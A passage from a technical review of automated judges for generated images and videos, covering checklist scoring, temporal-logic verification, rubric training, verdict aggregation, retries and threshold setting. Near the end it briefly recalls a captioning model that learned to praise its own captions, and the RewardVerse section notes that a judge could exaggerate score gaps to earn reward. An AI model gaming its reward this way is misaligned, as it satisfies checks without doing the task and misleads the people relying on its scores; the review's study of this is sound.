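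Some motion is invisible in still frames, even to people. *Time Blindness* (2025) used videos whose content appears only through movement. People identified more than 95 percent of the content at 20 to 30 frames per second and none at one frame per second. Models of the time, including GPT-4o, scored zero at every frame rate.

### A separate checklist for each kind of fault

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FIRM-Video*, take their criteria from a different source for each of three scores:

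- For *instruction following*, a language model splits the prompt into yes/no questions and gives each an importance from 1 to 5.
- For *world coherence*, a VLM lists the objects and actions in the video without seeing the prompt. A language model then writes questions about each one, such as whether an object keeps its structure or a movement is physically plausible. This second model does see the prompt, so that it can allow for intended fantasy, such as a teapot whose shadow is a flock of birds.
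- For *perceptual quality*, the judge uses a fixed list of defects that people compiled, such as blur and flicker.

For the first two scores, a commercial VLM answers every question before a program calculates the result. Suppose the cat in our video jumps before the hand takes the apple, and the apple passes through the fingers. The checklist for instruction following might look like this:

| Question | Importance | Verdict |
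|---|---|---|
| Are there three apples on a plate at the start? | 4 | Yes |
| Does a hand take one apple off the plate? | 5 | Yes |
| Does a cat jump onto the table? | 5 | Yes |
| Does the cat jump after the hand takes the apple? | 3 | No |
| Does the camera stay still? | 2 | Yes |

The weighted share of questions passed is 16/19 = 0.84. Zhang and colleagues convert scores from 0.70 up to 0.85 into 3 out of 5 and reserve 5 for videos that pass every question. If the language model had given the order an importance of 2, the same video would have scored 0.89 and received a 4.

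World coherence uses a weighted average over the objects and actions:

s = (α₁c₁ + … + αₙcₙ) / (α₁ + … + αₙ)

Here c is the share of questions about one object or action that reveal no fault. The weight α rises with importance, from 1 to 5. Suppose the list contains the apples (weight 3.5), the cat (5), the taking of the apple (5) and the jump (3.5), with two questions each. If one question reveals that the apple passes through the fingers, c is 0.5 for the taking and 1 for the rest, so the score is 14.5/17 = 0.85. That converts to 4 out of 5, which is generous given the fault. Averaging within each object or action keeps a busy video from losing points because it prompts more questions, but it also dilutes a serious fault.

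Missing evidence lowers the requirement score but not the coherence score. A requirement that the judge can't verify counts as unmet, so a generator loses points if the cat's jump falls between frames. But the judge has to detect a coherence fault to count it, so an apple that passes through the fingers between frames doesn't lower the score.

Running all these models on every video takes a lot of computation, so Zhang and colleagues used the process to score 29,348 videos and trained smaller models on the results. One of these, FIRM-Video-8B, takes eight frames as input and writes a short explanation and a score without making a checklist. In one published example, it took a point off a breakfast scene because a cartoon figure on a placemat was garbled, although the prompt didn't mention the figure.

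Human experts scored 250 videos from 1 to 5. The table gives each judge's average error in points, so lower is better:

| Judge | Instruction following | World coherence | Perceptual quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full checklist process | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| FIRM-Video-8B (from Qwen3-VL-8B) | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B before training | 0.93 | 1.79 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 0.62 | 1.66 | 0.95 |
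| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.77 | 1.27 | 1.44 |

GPT-5 scored instruction following slightly more accurately without a checklist. The checklists seem to matter most for world coherence, where the prompt gives the judge little guidance. But part of their advantage there comes from matching how the experts use the five-point scale. Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings, was 0.63 for the full process on coherence, 0.54 for Gemini and 0.53 for FIRM-Video-8B. Zhang and colleagues don't name the commercial model that checks the questions, so we can't tell how much of the result is due to that model rather than to the checklists.

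Using FIRM-Video-8B to pick the best of eight videos for each prompt improved the total VBench score for all three generators tested, but for two of them the selected videos had less motion than randomly chosen ones. For CogVideoX-2B, VBench's score for the amount of motion fell from 73.6 to 65.3. One possible reason is that a yes/no question about whether a cat jumps gives no extra credit for a more energetic jump.

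### Turning the prompt into a formal specification

In the FIRM-Video checklist, the order of events is one question among many, and the judge has to answer it from all the frames at once. *FVScore* (Do, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses a program for that step instead. It draws on formal verification, in which engineers write exact rules for how a system may behave over time and check them automatically.

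Gemini 3 Flash turns the prompt into short statements and gives each one an operator from *linear temporal logic*, a notation for such rules. A judge, usually the same model, then rates how confident it is that the statement holds at different points in the video. The operator determines how the program combines these ratings:

- *Always* means that the statement should hold throughout. Its score is the average confidence.
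- *Eventually* means that it should hold at least once. Its score is the highest confidence.
- *Until* expresses order. It goes on the second event and names the first. Its score is the lowest confidence that the first event held or happened before the second.

With invented confidence values, the apple prompt could give these scores:

| Statement | Operator | Correct order | Cat jumps first |
|---|---|---|---|
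| Three apples are on a plate | Eventually | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A hand takes one apple off the plate | Eventually | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A cat jumps onto the table | Until, after the hand takes the apple | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The camera stays still | Always | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Average | | 0.90 | 0.70 |

A criterion can be wrong because it uses the wrong operator. If the first statement used "always", the video would lose points when the hand takes an apple, even though the prompt asks for that. The published instructions for "until" are also ambiguous. One line calls for it whenever two events happen in order, but another restricts it to cases where one event "precedes and enables another". Taking an apple doesn't enable a cat to jump, so a model that follows the second line could leave out the order.

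FVScore also includes criteria that the prompt doesn't state. It records the state of each object in selected frames and summarises the changes, such as a plate going from three apples to two. Gemini uses this summary to write four types of physical rule. Some things, such as the number of apples, must never change without a reason. An effect can happen only while its cause is present, so an apple can leave the plate only while a hand is touching it. A process must finish once it has started, so a cat in mid-air has to land. Objects and sounds must also be plausible. Other criteria require objects to keep their identity and sounds to match what is on screen.

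The third type can produce wrong criteria for short videos. One example in the instructions is that "a lit fire must eventually go out", but a fire can easily outlast an eight-second clip.

An earlier system, NeuS-V, also used temporal logic, but it multiplied confidences across frames. If a judge is 95 percent confident in each of eight frames, the product is 0.66, and with 16 frames it falls to 0.44, although the video is no worse. FVScore averages the confidences instead, so its score stays at 0.95. Do and colleagues acknowledge that averaging gives too little weight to short, serious faults. An object that vanishes completely in one of eight frames can still score about 0.88 for "always" being present.

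Before averaging the results for its statements, FVScore removes the statements whose violation people would hardly notice. It uses Gemini to choose which ones to remove, giving it examples from videos that people rated highly or poorly. This step raised the Pearson correlation with human ratings of physical plausibility from 0.33 to 0.56, where 1 means that the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line. Much of the agreement on physics therefore depends on selecting the faults that people mind, as well as on detecting them.

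Do and colleagues tested FVScore on 400 videos made from 200 prompts with several events, deadlines and exceptions. Its Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.58 for the match with the prompt, compared with 0.41 for the best alternative. For consistency over time, it was 0.44, compared with 0.24. They describe a typical error that other judges missed, in which a guard has to tap a badge to enter a corridor but the door starts to open before the tap. A judge that assesses the scene as a whole may miss this error because the guard does go in.

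FVScore's advantage is smaller on simpler prompts. On EvalCrafter, an older collection, it reached 0.73 for the match with the prompt, and the best alternative reached 0.70. For consistency, that alternative was ahead, 0.59 to 0.58. The harder prompts may also favour FVScore, because Do and colleagues built them around the kinds of temporal rules it can express.

Without the final filtering step, replacing every operator with "always" reduced the correlation for prompt match from 0.55 to 0.18. This is a harsh comparison because "always" requires a momentary event, such as a jump, to last for the whole video. Using four times as many frames also lowered the correlation, to 0.28. Fast movement blurred some frames, and in those the system briefly lost track of objects and reported faults that weren't there. Using more frames can therefore make the system less likely to miss an event but also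 lead to more wrong verdicts.

FVScore makes about 23 model calls per video and costs less than ten cents.

### Missing scenes in long videos

Criteria for longer videos have to account for the possibility that a whole scene is missing. *LoCoT2V-Bench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has 234 prompts based on real videos of 30 to 60 seconds. The prompts average 249 words and describe several scenes, with details about characters, backgrounds and camera movements.

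The judge first asks whether each scene exists. If it doesn't, the judge skips all the questions about it, much as dependency trees skip questions about a missing object in an image. The skipped scene still counts in the final score:

S = (g₁F₁ + … + gₙFₙ) / n

Here n is the number of scenes in the prompt, g is 1 if a scene exists and 0 if it doesn't, and F is the scene's score.

F is the average of up to three parts: characters, background and camera movement. To score a character, the judge first has to find them by answering a question such as "is there a tall man?" Later questions refer to that man, so the judge is less likely to attribute someone else's coat to him. If the judge doesn't find him, all his actions score zero.

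Suppose a prompt has one scene in a kitchen and another in a garden. The kitchen scene scores 0.8 for characters, 1 for background and 0 for camera movement, so F is 0.6. If the garden scene is missing, the video scores 0.3. Camera movement depends on a single yes/no question, so one wrong verdict about a zoom changes a scene's score by about 0.33. A wrong "no" about whether the scene exists lowers the score much more.

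The formula doesn't account for the order of the scenes, so a video that shows the garden before the kitchen could get full marks. However, Zheng and colleagues have a model rate narrative flow separately.

Software checks persistence without questions, by tracking each character through the video and comparing the character's appearance at different moments. Of 17 generation methods, the best scored 55 percent for consistent characters and most scored below 50, while nearly all scored above 95 for consistent backgrounds. Kling 3.0 had the best score on the detailed questions, at 57 percent.

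Three annotators rated 5 percent of the videos. Scores from the detailed questions had a Spearman correlation of 0.53 with their ratings, compared with 0.67 for a single Qwen3-VL-8B score of how well the video matched the prompt overall. The annotators may also have rated the videos on overall impression, which would favour the single score.

### Rubrics calibrated in training

Unlike the systems above, *RewardVerse* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains the rubric writer. One model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, learns both to write rubrics and to score videos with them. The paper uses EvalVerse, a benchmark with 16 dimensions, including action, consistency, camera movement and continuity between shots.

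They were trying to fix a problem with plain scores. When the untrained model simply wrote a score from 1 to 5 for each of 240 videos, its average was 4.75, while people's was about 3.65. In 182 of 240 pairs, both videos got the same score. Tang and colleagues therefore use the probability P that the model assigns to each possible score:

c = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + 4 × P(4) + 5 × P(5)

If the model gives a score of 4 a probability of 0.6 and a score of 5 a probability of 0.4, the result is 4.4. The system scores each theme in the rubric this way and takes a weighted average.

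Training starts from *seed rubrics*, one set per dimension. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes them from 30 preference pairs per dimension, drafting, checking and revising them in a loop like the one in Auto-Rubric as Reward. In the first stage, the model being trained learns to score with these rubrics. In the second, it learns to write its own rubrics for each prompt and dimension without seeing the video. GRPO rewards a rubric when the preferred video scores clearly higher under it than the other video.

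That reward would be risky for the judge, which could earn more simply by exaggerating every difference. In the second stage, the judge therefore learns only to match the size of the gap in human scores:

loss = |(score of preferred video − score of other video) − human gap| / 4

If people rated two videos one point apart and the judge rated them 0.4 points apart, the loss is 0.15. It would rise to 0.5 if the judge rated them three points apart.

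The table gives Pearson correlations with human ratings for the dimensions closest to time and motion, followed by the average for all 16:

| Dimension | Seed rubrics, untrained model | Rubrics for each prompt, untrained model | Rubrics for each prompt, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Consistency | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Camera movement | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| Continuity between shots | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
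| Average of all 16 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.53 |

Writing a rubric for each prompt made little difference without training. The untrained model's Spearman correlation was 0.25 with these rubrics and 0.27 with the seed rubrics, while the trained system reached 0.42. The untrained model had a higher Pearson correlation, 0.36, when it used no rubric.

Most of the improvement seems to come from better scoring rather than better criteria. Training the judge with the seed rubrics unchanged brought the average to 0.46, while training on the same number of pairs without any rubric gave 0.44. Learning to write rubrics for each prompt then added about 0.07 to the 0.46, some of which may come from the judge's further training in the second stage.

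Tang and colleagues also tested the model on VideoGen-RewardBench, a separate set of more than 26,500 video pairs. Leaving out ties, it agreed with people on visual quality for 66.0 percent of pairs, compared with 63.0 percent for VideoScore2, the next best model apart from VideoReward. On how well the videos matched the prompt, a dimension it wasn't trained on, it reached 62.3 percent, compared with 61.1 percent for VisionReward. VideoReward did much better, at 75.6 and 72.2 percent, but its training data came from the same source as the benchmark.

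RewardVerse scores each video alone to avoid position bias. When the untrained model chose between two videos, swapping their order changed its choice in 79 percent of 48 pairs. Seed rubrics reduced this to 56 percent, which is still above the 50 percent expected from random choice.

### Which results can be compared

Several of these results use Spearman's measure, so they may look comparable:

| System | Videos in the test | What people rated | Spearman correlation |
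|---|---|---|---|
| FIRM-Video, full process | 250 short videos | Instruction following | 0.69 |
| FIRM-Video, full process | The same 250 | World coherence | 0.63 |
| FVScore | 400 videos with several events | Match with the prompt | 0.57 |
| FVScore | The same 400 | Physical plausibility | 0.53 |
| LoCoT2V-Bench, detailed questions | 5 percent of its long videos | Match with the prompt | 0.53 |
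| RewardVerse, after training | EvalVerse videos | Average of 16 dimensions | 0.42 |

Each system was tested with different videos, prompts and raters, so these figures don't show that FIRM-Video is the best judge. The same judge's results can differ considerably between tests. FVScore's correlation for how well videos match their prompts was 0.73 on EvalCrafter but 0.57 on FVScore's own harder prompts. VideoScore2's correlation dropped from 0.58 on one collection to 0.37 on those harder prompts. Zhang and colleagues also chose videos that covered the full range of quality, which are easier to rank than videos of similar quality.

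The other measures can't be converted into these correlations either. An average error, such as 0.8 points, depends on how a judge uses the scale, and agreement on pairs depends on how different the two videos in each pair are. Judges can be ranked only if they were tested on the same videos and ratings, as FIRM-Video and GPT-5 were on the 250 short videos.

Disagreement among people also limits how closely a judge can match their ratings. *Video-Bench* (2025) had GPT-4o describe a video, answer generated questions about it and then score how well the video matched the prompt. For visual quality and motion, GPT-4o compared several videos instead. The benchmark measured agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Human raters reached 0.52 with each other and 0.50 with the judge. For colour, the judge reached 0.54 with people, compared with 0.55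 between people. For motion and consistency over time, it reached only 0.48 each, compared with 0.57 between people.

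## How do verdicts on single criteria become a decision to accept or reject?

Suppose a judge passes an image on seven of eight criteria. The developer must then decide whether to show it to the user, generate another one or keep it as training data. The choice depends on the rule for combining the verdicts, and two common rules can lead to opposite choices for the same image.

### Five rules for combining verdicts

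In the formulas below, v is 1 if the output passes a criterion and 0 if it fails, w is the criterion's weight, and n is the number of criteria. The last column applies each rule to the watercolour with four apples instead of three, which fails one of eight criteria.

| Rule | Formula | Four-apple image |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | S = (v₁ + … + vₙ) / n | 0.875 |
| Weighted mean | S = (w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) | 0.70 if the count has a weight of 3 and the rest have 1 |
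| All-must-pass gate | G = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ | 0, so reject |
| Threshold | Accept if S ≥ τ | Accept if τ is 0.8 and S is the plain mean |
| Pairwise comparison | Choose a over b if S(a) > S(b) | Beats an image that passes six criteria |

Both averages let strengths make up for faults, but the gate doesn't. A pairwise comparison always produces a winner, so it can't reject anything by itself.

Many systems combine these rules. *AsymmetryZero* (2026) has several judges vote on each criterion and passes it only if more than half approve. It then adds up the weights of the passed criteria and accepts the output if the total reaches a threshold. Wei and colleagues apply their gate for captions only to essential facts and average the rest.

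*COMFYCLAW* (2026), in which an AI agent builds and revises image-generation workflows, adds an overall quality score to a checklist:

r = 0.6 × (share of criteria passed) + 0.4 × (quality score / 10)

If the four-apple image has a quality score of 9, it gets 0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.885. An image that passes all eight criteria but has a quality score of 6 gets 0.84, so the image with the wrong number of apples scores higher.

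Some systems use the probability that the judge assigns to the right answer instead of a plain verdict. *LatentUM* (2026) multiplies these probabilities, so one low value pulls down the whole score, much as a single failure does under a gate. The geometric mean, the nth root of the product, penalizes a low value less severely. If nine criteria have a probability of 0.95 and one has 0.01, the arithmetic mean is 0.86, the geometric mean is 0.60 and the product is 0.006.

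The choice of how to average the verdicts can make a large difference to a generator's published score. *Is It the Agent or the Retry?* (Xu, Zeng and Zhao, 2026) tested the generator Z-Image-Turbo on GenEval 2, a benchmark whose prompts each combine three to ten elements. The same images scored 77.2 out of 100 with the plain mean and 30.4 with the geometric mean.

### Small errors over many criteria

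Suppose there are ten criteria and the judge is right 95 percent of the time on each, with independent errors. A flawless output passes the gate only if all ten verdicts are right, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60, so the gate rejects about 40 percent of flawless outputs. An output with one flaw passes only if the judge misses the flaw and gets the other nine verdicts right, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.95⁹ = 0.03.

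Under an eight-of-ten threshold, a flawless output passes if the judge makes no more than two errors:

0.95¹⁰ + 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ + 45 × 0.05² × 0.95⁸ = 0.99

The same kind of calculation gives the other figures in this table:

| Passes required | Flawless outputs rejected | Accepted with one flaw | Accepted with two flaws | Accepted with three flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 40% | 3% | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |
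| 9 of 10 | 9% | 65% | 7% | 0.5% |
| 8 of 10 | 1% | 93% | 69% | 10% |

The eight-of-ten rule accepts most outputs with one or two flaws because it allows two failures. With a perfect judge, it would accept all of them. Any threshold that tolerates mistakes by the judge also tolerates mistakes by the generator, because it can't distinguish between them.

A gate that requires an output to pass every criterion rejects more flawless outputs as the checklist gets longer. If the judge is right 95 percent of the time on each criterion and its errors are independent, a gate with thirty criteria rejects about 79 percent of flawless outputs (1 − 0.95³⁰). The judge would have to be right 99.8 percent of the time on each criterion to bring this down to 5 percent. The judge for Arena-T2I Hard agrees with a human annotator only 93 percent of the time, so a strict gate would be a poor choice for its long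 checklists.

### When errors occur together

Errors are often not independent. Suppose the judge is right 99 percent of the time on nine images out of ten but only 59 percent of the time on the tenth, perhaps because it is dark or crowded. Its average accuracy is still 95 percent. With ten criteria, the gate rejects 19 percent of flawless outputs, compared with 40 percent if errors were independent, while the eight-of-ten threshold rejects 8 percent instead of 1. The gate rejects fewer because one error is enough to reject an image, so further errors on the same image make no difference. The threshold rejects more because it takes three errors on the same image to reject it, which happens more often when errors are concentrated on difficult images.

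Liang and colleagues' rule for missing objects can turn one mistake by the judge into several failed questions. If the judge overlooks the plate in a perfect watercolour of an apple, three questions fail, the image's score falls below a threshold of 0.8, and the image is rejected.

Other shared errors make a judge too lenient. In a *halo effect*, a good overall impression improves the verdicts on separate qualities. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its LLM judges assess one criterion at a time in its main tests to avoid this. Suppose a halo effect makes a judge pass every criterion for one image in twenty, and the judge is otherwise always right. The gate then accepts 5 percent of images with three flaws, compared with under 0.1 percent if the errors were independent.

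As with RubiCap's teacher models, having several judges vote on each criterion helps only if they make different mistakes. If three independent judges are each right 95 percent of the time, their majority is right 99.3 percent of the time, and a ten-criterion gate rejects only 7 percent of flawless outputs. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for how many independent judges a panel is worth when its members share mistakes:

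effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine language models on a text task, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

Asking the same judge again helps even less if it repeats its mistakes. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), three repeated verdicts on criteria for medical answers were unanimous 92 percent of the time, but this agreement doesn't show that the verdicts were correct.

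The remaining disagreements can affect many decisions. *PPTBench* (2026), a test in which coding agents recreate slides, judged each of one model's 2,500 results three times. A result had to pass the gates in at least two of the three rounds. Requiring only one pass would have let through 97 more results, and requiring all three would have rejected 161 more.

### Choosing the best of several samples

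In *best-of-N selection*, the generator makes N outputs for the same prompt, the judge scores each one, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. This method needs no threshold, but the scores must distinguish between the candidates. Yes/no checklists often produce ties, so *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues, 2026) uses the probability that the judge assigns to "yes" as the score.

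They also timed how long it took to generate and judge six candidates with SANA-Sprint, a generator that makes an image in a single step. This took 1.66 seconds with a conventional VLM judge and 0.77 seconds with a judge that read the generator's internal values instead of the finished picture. The judge's speed matters much less for slower generators. Xu and colleagues found that a call to their small judge added only 2 percent to the time of a generator that takes four seconds per image.

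Selection can only return one of the samples. If all six watercolours have four apples, the selected one will too. *MathVis* (2026), a benchmark for mathematical figures, counts a task as solved if at least one of three attempts passes its strict test. The resulting score is the highest that choosing among the three could achieve, and a judge that sometimes picks a failing attempt over a passing one will score lower.

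The winner's score is also usually too high, because errors in a candidate's favour help it win. Arbuzov calculates the average overestimate as follows:

overestimate = √(V(1 − λ)) × m

V is the variance of the judge's error. The reliability λ is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in quality. The factor m is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for four candidates. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 and λ is 0.5, the highest-scoring of four candidates gets a score about 0.07 too high on average. A developer who wants to know how good the selected images are therefore needs to score them again, preferably with a different judge.

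### Retrying until the judge accepts

A system can also generate one output at a time and stop when the judge accepts one. Easy prompts then need few attempts. Xu and colleagues derive the results from three numbers: the share q of the generator's images that are correct, the share t of correct images that the judge accepts, and the share f of wrong images that it accepts. The probability that it accepts any one image is s = qt + (1 − q)f. Without a limit on attempts:

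share of accepted images that are correct = qt / s
average number of attempts = 1 / s

If the system makes at most R attempts, the average number of attempts falls to (1 − (1 − s)^R) / s. The judge rejects all R images with probability (1 − s)^R, in which case the system returns the one with the highest score.

Suppose half of a generator's images are flawless and half have one flaw, and the judge is right on 95 percent of criteria, as before. Without a limit on attempts, the rules lead to very different results:

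| Rule | Accepted images that are flawless | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 51% | 1.04 |
| 10 of 10 | 95% | 3.2 |
| 30 of 30 | 95% | 8.9 |

The eight-of-ten rule accepts nearly everything, so retrying achieves almost nothing. The gate works well here, even though it rejects 40 percent of flawless images, because a rejection only means another attempt. Going from ten to thirty criteria slows the process but doesn't make the accepted images less reliable. However, if only one image in twenty is flawless and the rest have one flaw, half of the images the gate accepts are flawed.

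### Agents compared with simple retries

Many image systems use an AI agent that plans, rewrites prompts, chooses generators and revises its work. Their developers usually compare the results with a single image from a generator, which makes it hard to tell whether any improvement comes from the agent's decisions or just from having more attempts.

Xu and colleagues separated the two for four such systems. They took the strongest generator available to each system and gave it the original prompt up to four or five times, stopping as soon as a small judge gave an image a score of at least 0.8. The judge used no checklist and answered one yes/no question about the whole prompt. The official software of GenEval then scored the results on 553 short prompts about objects, counts, colours and positions. The table shows the share of correct images before and after adding the agent or the retries:

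| System | With the agent, as reported by its developers | With simple retries | Average images used by retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OctoT2I, which chooses among generators | 0.93 → 0.96 | 0.939 → 0.962 | 1.3 |
| GEMS, which plans and uses memory | 0.77 → 0.86 | 0.746 → 0.827 | 2.0 |
| D-OPCD, without learned skills | 0.782 → 0.835 | 0.746 → 0.827 | 2.0 |
| D-OPCD, with skills and further training | 0.782 → 0.918 | 0.746 → 0.827 | 2.0 |
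| GenPilot, which searches for better prompts | 0.658 → 0.696 | 0.665 → 0.818 | 2.3 |

Retries matched OctoT2I's accuracy and far exceeded GenPilot's. But OctoT2I used about 2.5 times less computation than retries by sending easy prompts to less compute-intensive generators. D-OPCD's full version improved much more than retries did.

For GEMS, retries with a specialised judge recovered 90 percent of the reported gain, but that judge's training had included prompts like GenEval's. Retries with a general-purpose judge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, recovered 63 percent when the threshold was suitable. At the original threshold of 0.8, the specialised judge accepted 5 to 15 percent of wrong images, while Qwen accepted 40 to 70 percent.

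On the longer prompts of GenEval 2, by contrast, a single image from Z-Image-Turbo scored 30.4 by the geometric mean, and retries raised this only to 34.6. Using the benchmark's own scorer to pick the best of five images gave 48.7, the highest score that any method of choosing among those five could reach. GEMS reported 63.5. Xu and colleagues conclude that at least 12 of those points probably come from planning and rewriting prompts. They couldn't rerun GEMS, so differences in set-up might explain part of the gap.

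### Revising instead of resampling

Verdicts on single criteria can also help a system decide what to change, which a single overall score can't. For the same purpose, *ImageDoctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scores four qualities separately and marks the faulty regions on the image.

In *ImageRSI*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared revision with resampling, allowing each method at most two images per request. Their judge scores an image on five qualities, such as fidelity to the request and physical plausibility. It accepts the image if the weighted average is at least 4.5 and no veto applies. Otherwise, the system makes a second image. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has no role in the loop, then evaluates the final image against a checklist of about eight or nine items and counts a request as successful only if every item passes.

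| What happens after a rejection | Successful requests |
|---|---|
| Nothing (first image only) | 53.4% |
| Use the same prompt again and keep the better image | 55.0% |
| Rewrite the prompt without saying what was wrong | 56.6% |
| Rewrite it to correct the specific faults | 57.8% |
| The same, with the original list of requirements held fixed | 65.7% |

Keeping the list fixed matters because a rewritten prompt can correct one fault but drop a requirement the first image met. The system also uses advice collected from earlier requests, and without that advice the otherwise full method reached only 55.7 percent. Naming the faults therefore seems to help mainly when combined with advice on how to fix them.

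The loop also depends heavily on its judge. On MindBench, a set of requests that call for knowledge or reasoning, the generator alone succeeded 22.4 percent of the time. The full system reached 24.2 percent with the weakest judge and 48.2 percent with one that Han and colleagues trained for the task.

*SciGen-Verifier* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar loop on scientific figures such as circuits and graphs. The judge returns a true/false verdict, an explanation and, if the verdict is false, instructions for correcting the figure. A "true" verdict ends the loop. Otherwise, the system edits the figure, or generates a new one if the instructions contain three or more corrections or ask for a complete redraw. With a limit of ten steps, the average score on GenExam, a benchmark of exam-style drawing tasks, rose from 58.7 to 63.5. It fell to 57.7 at the second step before recovering,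 so a revision can make a figure worse.

In this loop, SciGen-Verifier gives a single verdict without an explicit checklist. It is instructed to answer "true" only if the figure meets every requirement. Explicit criteria appear only in training, where a rubric writer lists checkpoints such as "Is the curve passing through the origin?" and the judge earns part of its reward for addressing them in its reasoning. These rubrics have nearly thirty checkpoints per figure, so judging each one separately and requiring all of them to pass would reject most correct figures if the judge were right only 95 percent of the time on each.

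The judge is better at detecting faults than at explaining how to fix them. On the benchmark Chen and colleagues built to test this, its verdict was right for 86.3 percent of figures, but it gave a valid correction for only 57.4 percent of the faulty ones. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the loop did slightly better, going from 59.4 to 64.9. Chen and colleagues compared different judges but did not compare revision with plain resampling, so some of the 4.8-point gain may come from having more attempts.

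### Filtering training data

Developers also use accept-or-reject decisions to clean training data, especially for image editing, where models often generate the examples. *SIA* (2026) trains a model to apply some changes from an example and leave out others. For each training image, Qwen2.5-VL-32B checks whether every requested edit is present and every excluded edit is absent. The system discards the image if either check fails.

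Other filters use the same criteria for every example. According to the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), the makers of the editing dataset Pico-Banana-400K had Gemini 2.5 Pro score each edit on compliance with the instruction (40 percent of the total), seamlessness (25 percent), preservation of the rest of the image (20 percent) and technical quality (15 percent). They kept edits whose weighted total reached a threshold. An edit that scores 0.4 for compliance and 1 for everything else gets 0.76, so it could pass a threshold of 0.7 despite largely ignoring the instruction. *CameraEditor* (2026) avoids this by requiring a minimum score on each of its five criteria.

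These filters can remove a lot of data. For *Visual Autoregressive Modeling for Instruction-Guided Image Editing* (2025), a VLM rejected about a million examples, leaving 3.92 million. *Mage-Flow* (2026) had VLMs vote on roughly 40 million synthetic examples and kept about 25 million.

Filtering training images doesn't necessarily produce a better generator. Xu and colleagues generated four images for each of 2,000 prompts and trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium either on images that passed a strict check or on randomly chosen images for the same prompts. The model trained on filtered images scored 0.733 on GenEval and the other scored 0.729, a difference well within the margin of error. For many easy prompts, all four images passed, so the filter removed nothing. For about a fifth of the prompts, none passed, so the training data had no examples of what the generator most needed to learn.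 A filter may help more when the raw data contains many serious errors, as editing data often does.

### Setting the threshold

The right threshold depends on the cost of accepting a flawed output (a *false acceptance*) and the cost of rejecting a good one (a *false rejection*). Let p be the probability that an output is good, given its verdicts. Accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A, where A is the cost of a false acceptance. Rejecting it has an expected cost of p × R, where R is now the cost of a false rejection. Accepting is cheaper if:

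p > A / (A + R)

If a false acceptance is nine times as bad as a false rejection, the system should accept only outputs that are more than 90 percent likely to be good.

To convert a verdict into p, we need to know how often the judge accepts good outputs (t) and bad ones (f). A "yes" multiplies the odds that an output is good by t/f, and a "no" multiplies them by (1 − t)/(1 − f). For images from Z-Image-Turbo, Qwen2.5-VL-7B accepted 97 percent of correct images and 54 percent of wrong ones, so its "yes" multiplies the odds by only 1.8, while its "no" divides them by about 15. If half the images are correct, a "yes" raises p from 50 to 64 percent and a "no" lowers it to 6 percent. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) uses the same principle to weight the votes of several judges, assuming that their errors are independent.

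The best rule also depends on how often the generator's outputs are flawless. This example assumes the same ten-criterion judge and exactly one flaw in each flawed output. If half the outputs are flawless, requiring all ten passes does the least harm of the three rules once a false acceptance is more than about half as harmful as a false rejection. If 90 percent are flawless, requiring all ten does the least harm only when a false acceptance is more than 4.6 times as harmful. Requiring nine is best between 2.3 and 4.6 times, and requiring eight is best below 2.3 times. A developer who switches to a better generator may therefore need to relax the rule.

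In a retry loop, a false rejection usually adds only a few seconds of computation, which favours a strict rule. In data filtering, it removes one good example, which matters little unless good examples of that kind are rare. In a system that makes long videos, it can trigger another generation that takes a lot of computation.

Choosing a threshold requires outputs with trustworthy labels. Xu and colleagues used 500 prompts that weren't in the test. For Qwen and the generator FLUX.1-schnell, the most accurate threshold was 0.999 rather than 0.8, and it raised the share of correct images from 0.722 to 0.766. It also required an average of 4.9 images per result, close to the limit of five. *EditVerse* (2025), which presents a video and image editor, checked a VLM's scores against the quality of the edits by eye before setting the thresholds for its training data.

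A system can defer its decision when a verdict is uncertain. *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026), which describes an image-generating agent, counts a criterion as passed if the expected answer has a probability of at least 0.50, failed if it is 0.20 or lower, and uncertain in between. A developer could send uncertain outputs to a person when a human check costs less than the expected cost of either accepting or rejecting. Suppose a false acceptance costs 10, a false rejection costs 1 and a human check costs 0.5. If p is the probability that the output is acceptable, the system should accept when p is above 0.95, reject when p is below 0.50 and ask a person in between.

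Errors can also do more harm on some criteria than on others, which is a reason to apply the gate only to the essential ones. Suppose three of the ten criteria are essential, and an output must pass all three plus at least five of the other seven. If the judge is 95 percent accurate on each criterion and its errors are independent, this rule rejects about 15 percent of flawless outputs, compared with 40 percent when all ten criteria must pass. It accepts 4.5 percent of outputs whose only flaw is that they fail one essential criterion.

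## Does training on criteria-based rewards make image generators better?

Selection and retries leave the generator unchanged, so every request needs extra images. Training the generator on the same verdicts could make its first image better. It could also teach the generator to pass the criteria in ways nobody wanted, as happened when the captioning model learned to praise its own captions.

### Ten criteria as the whole reward

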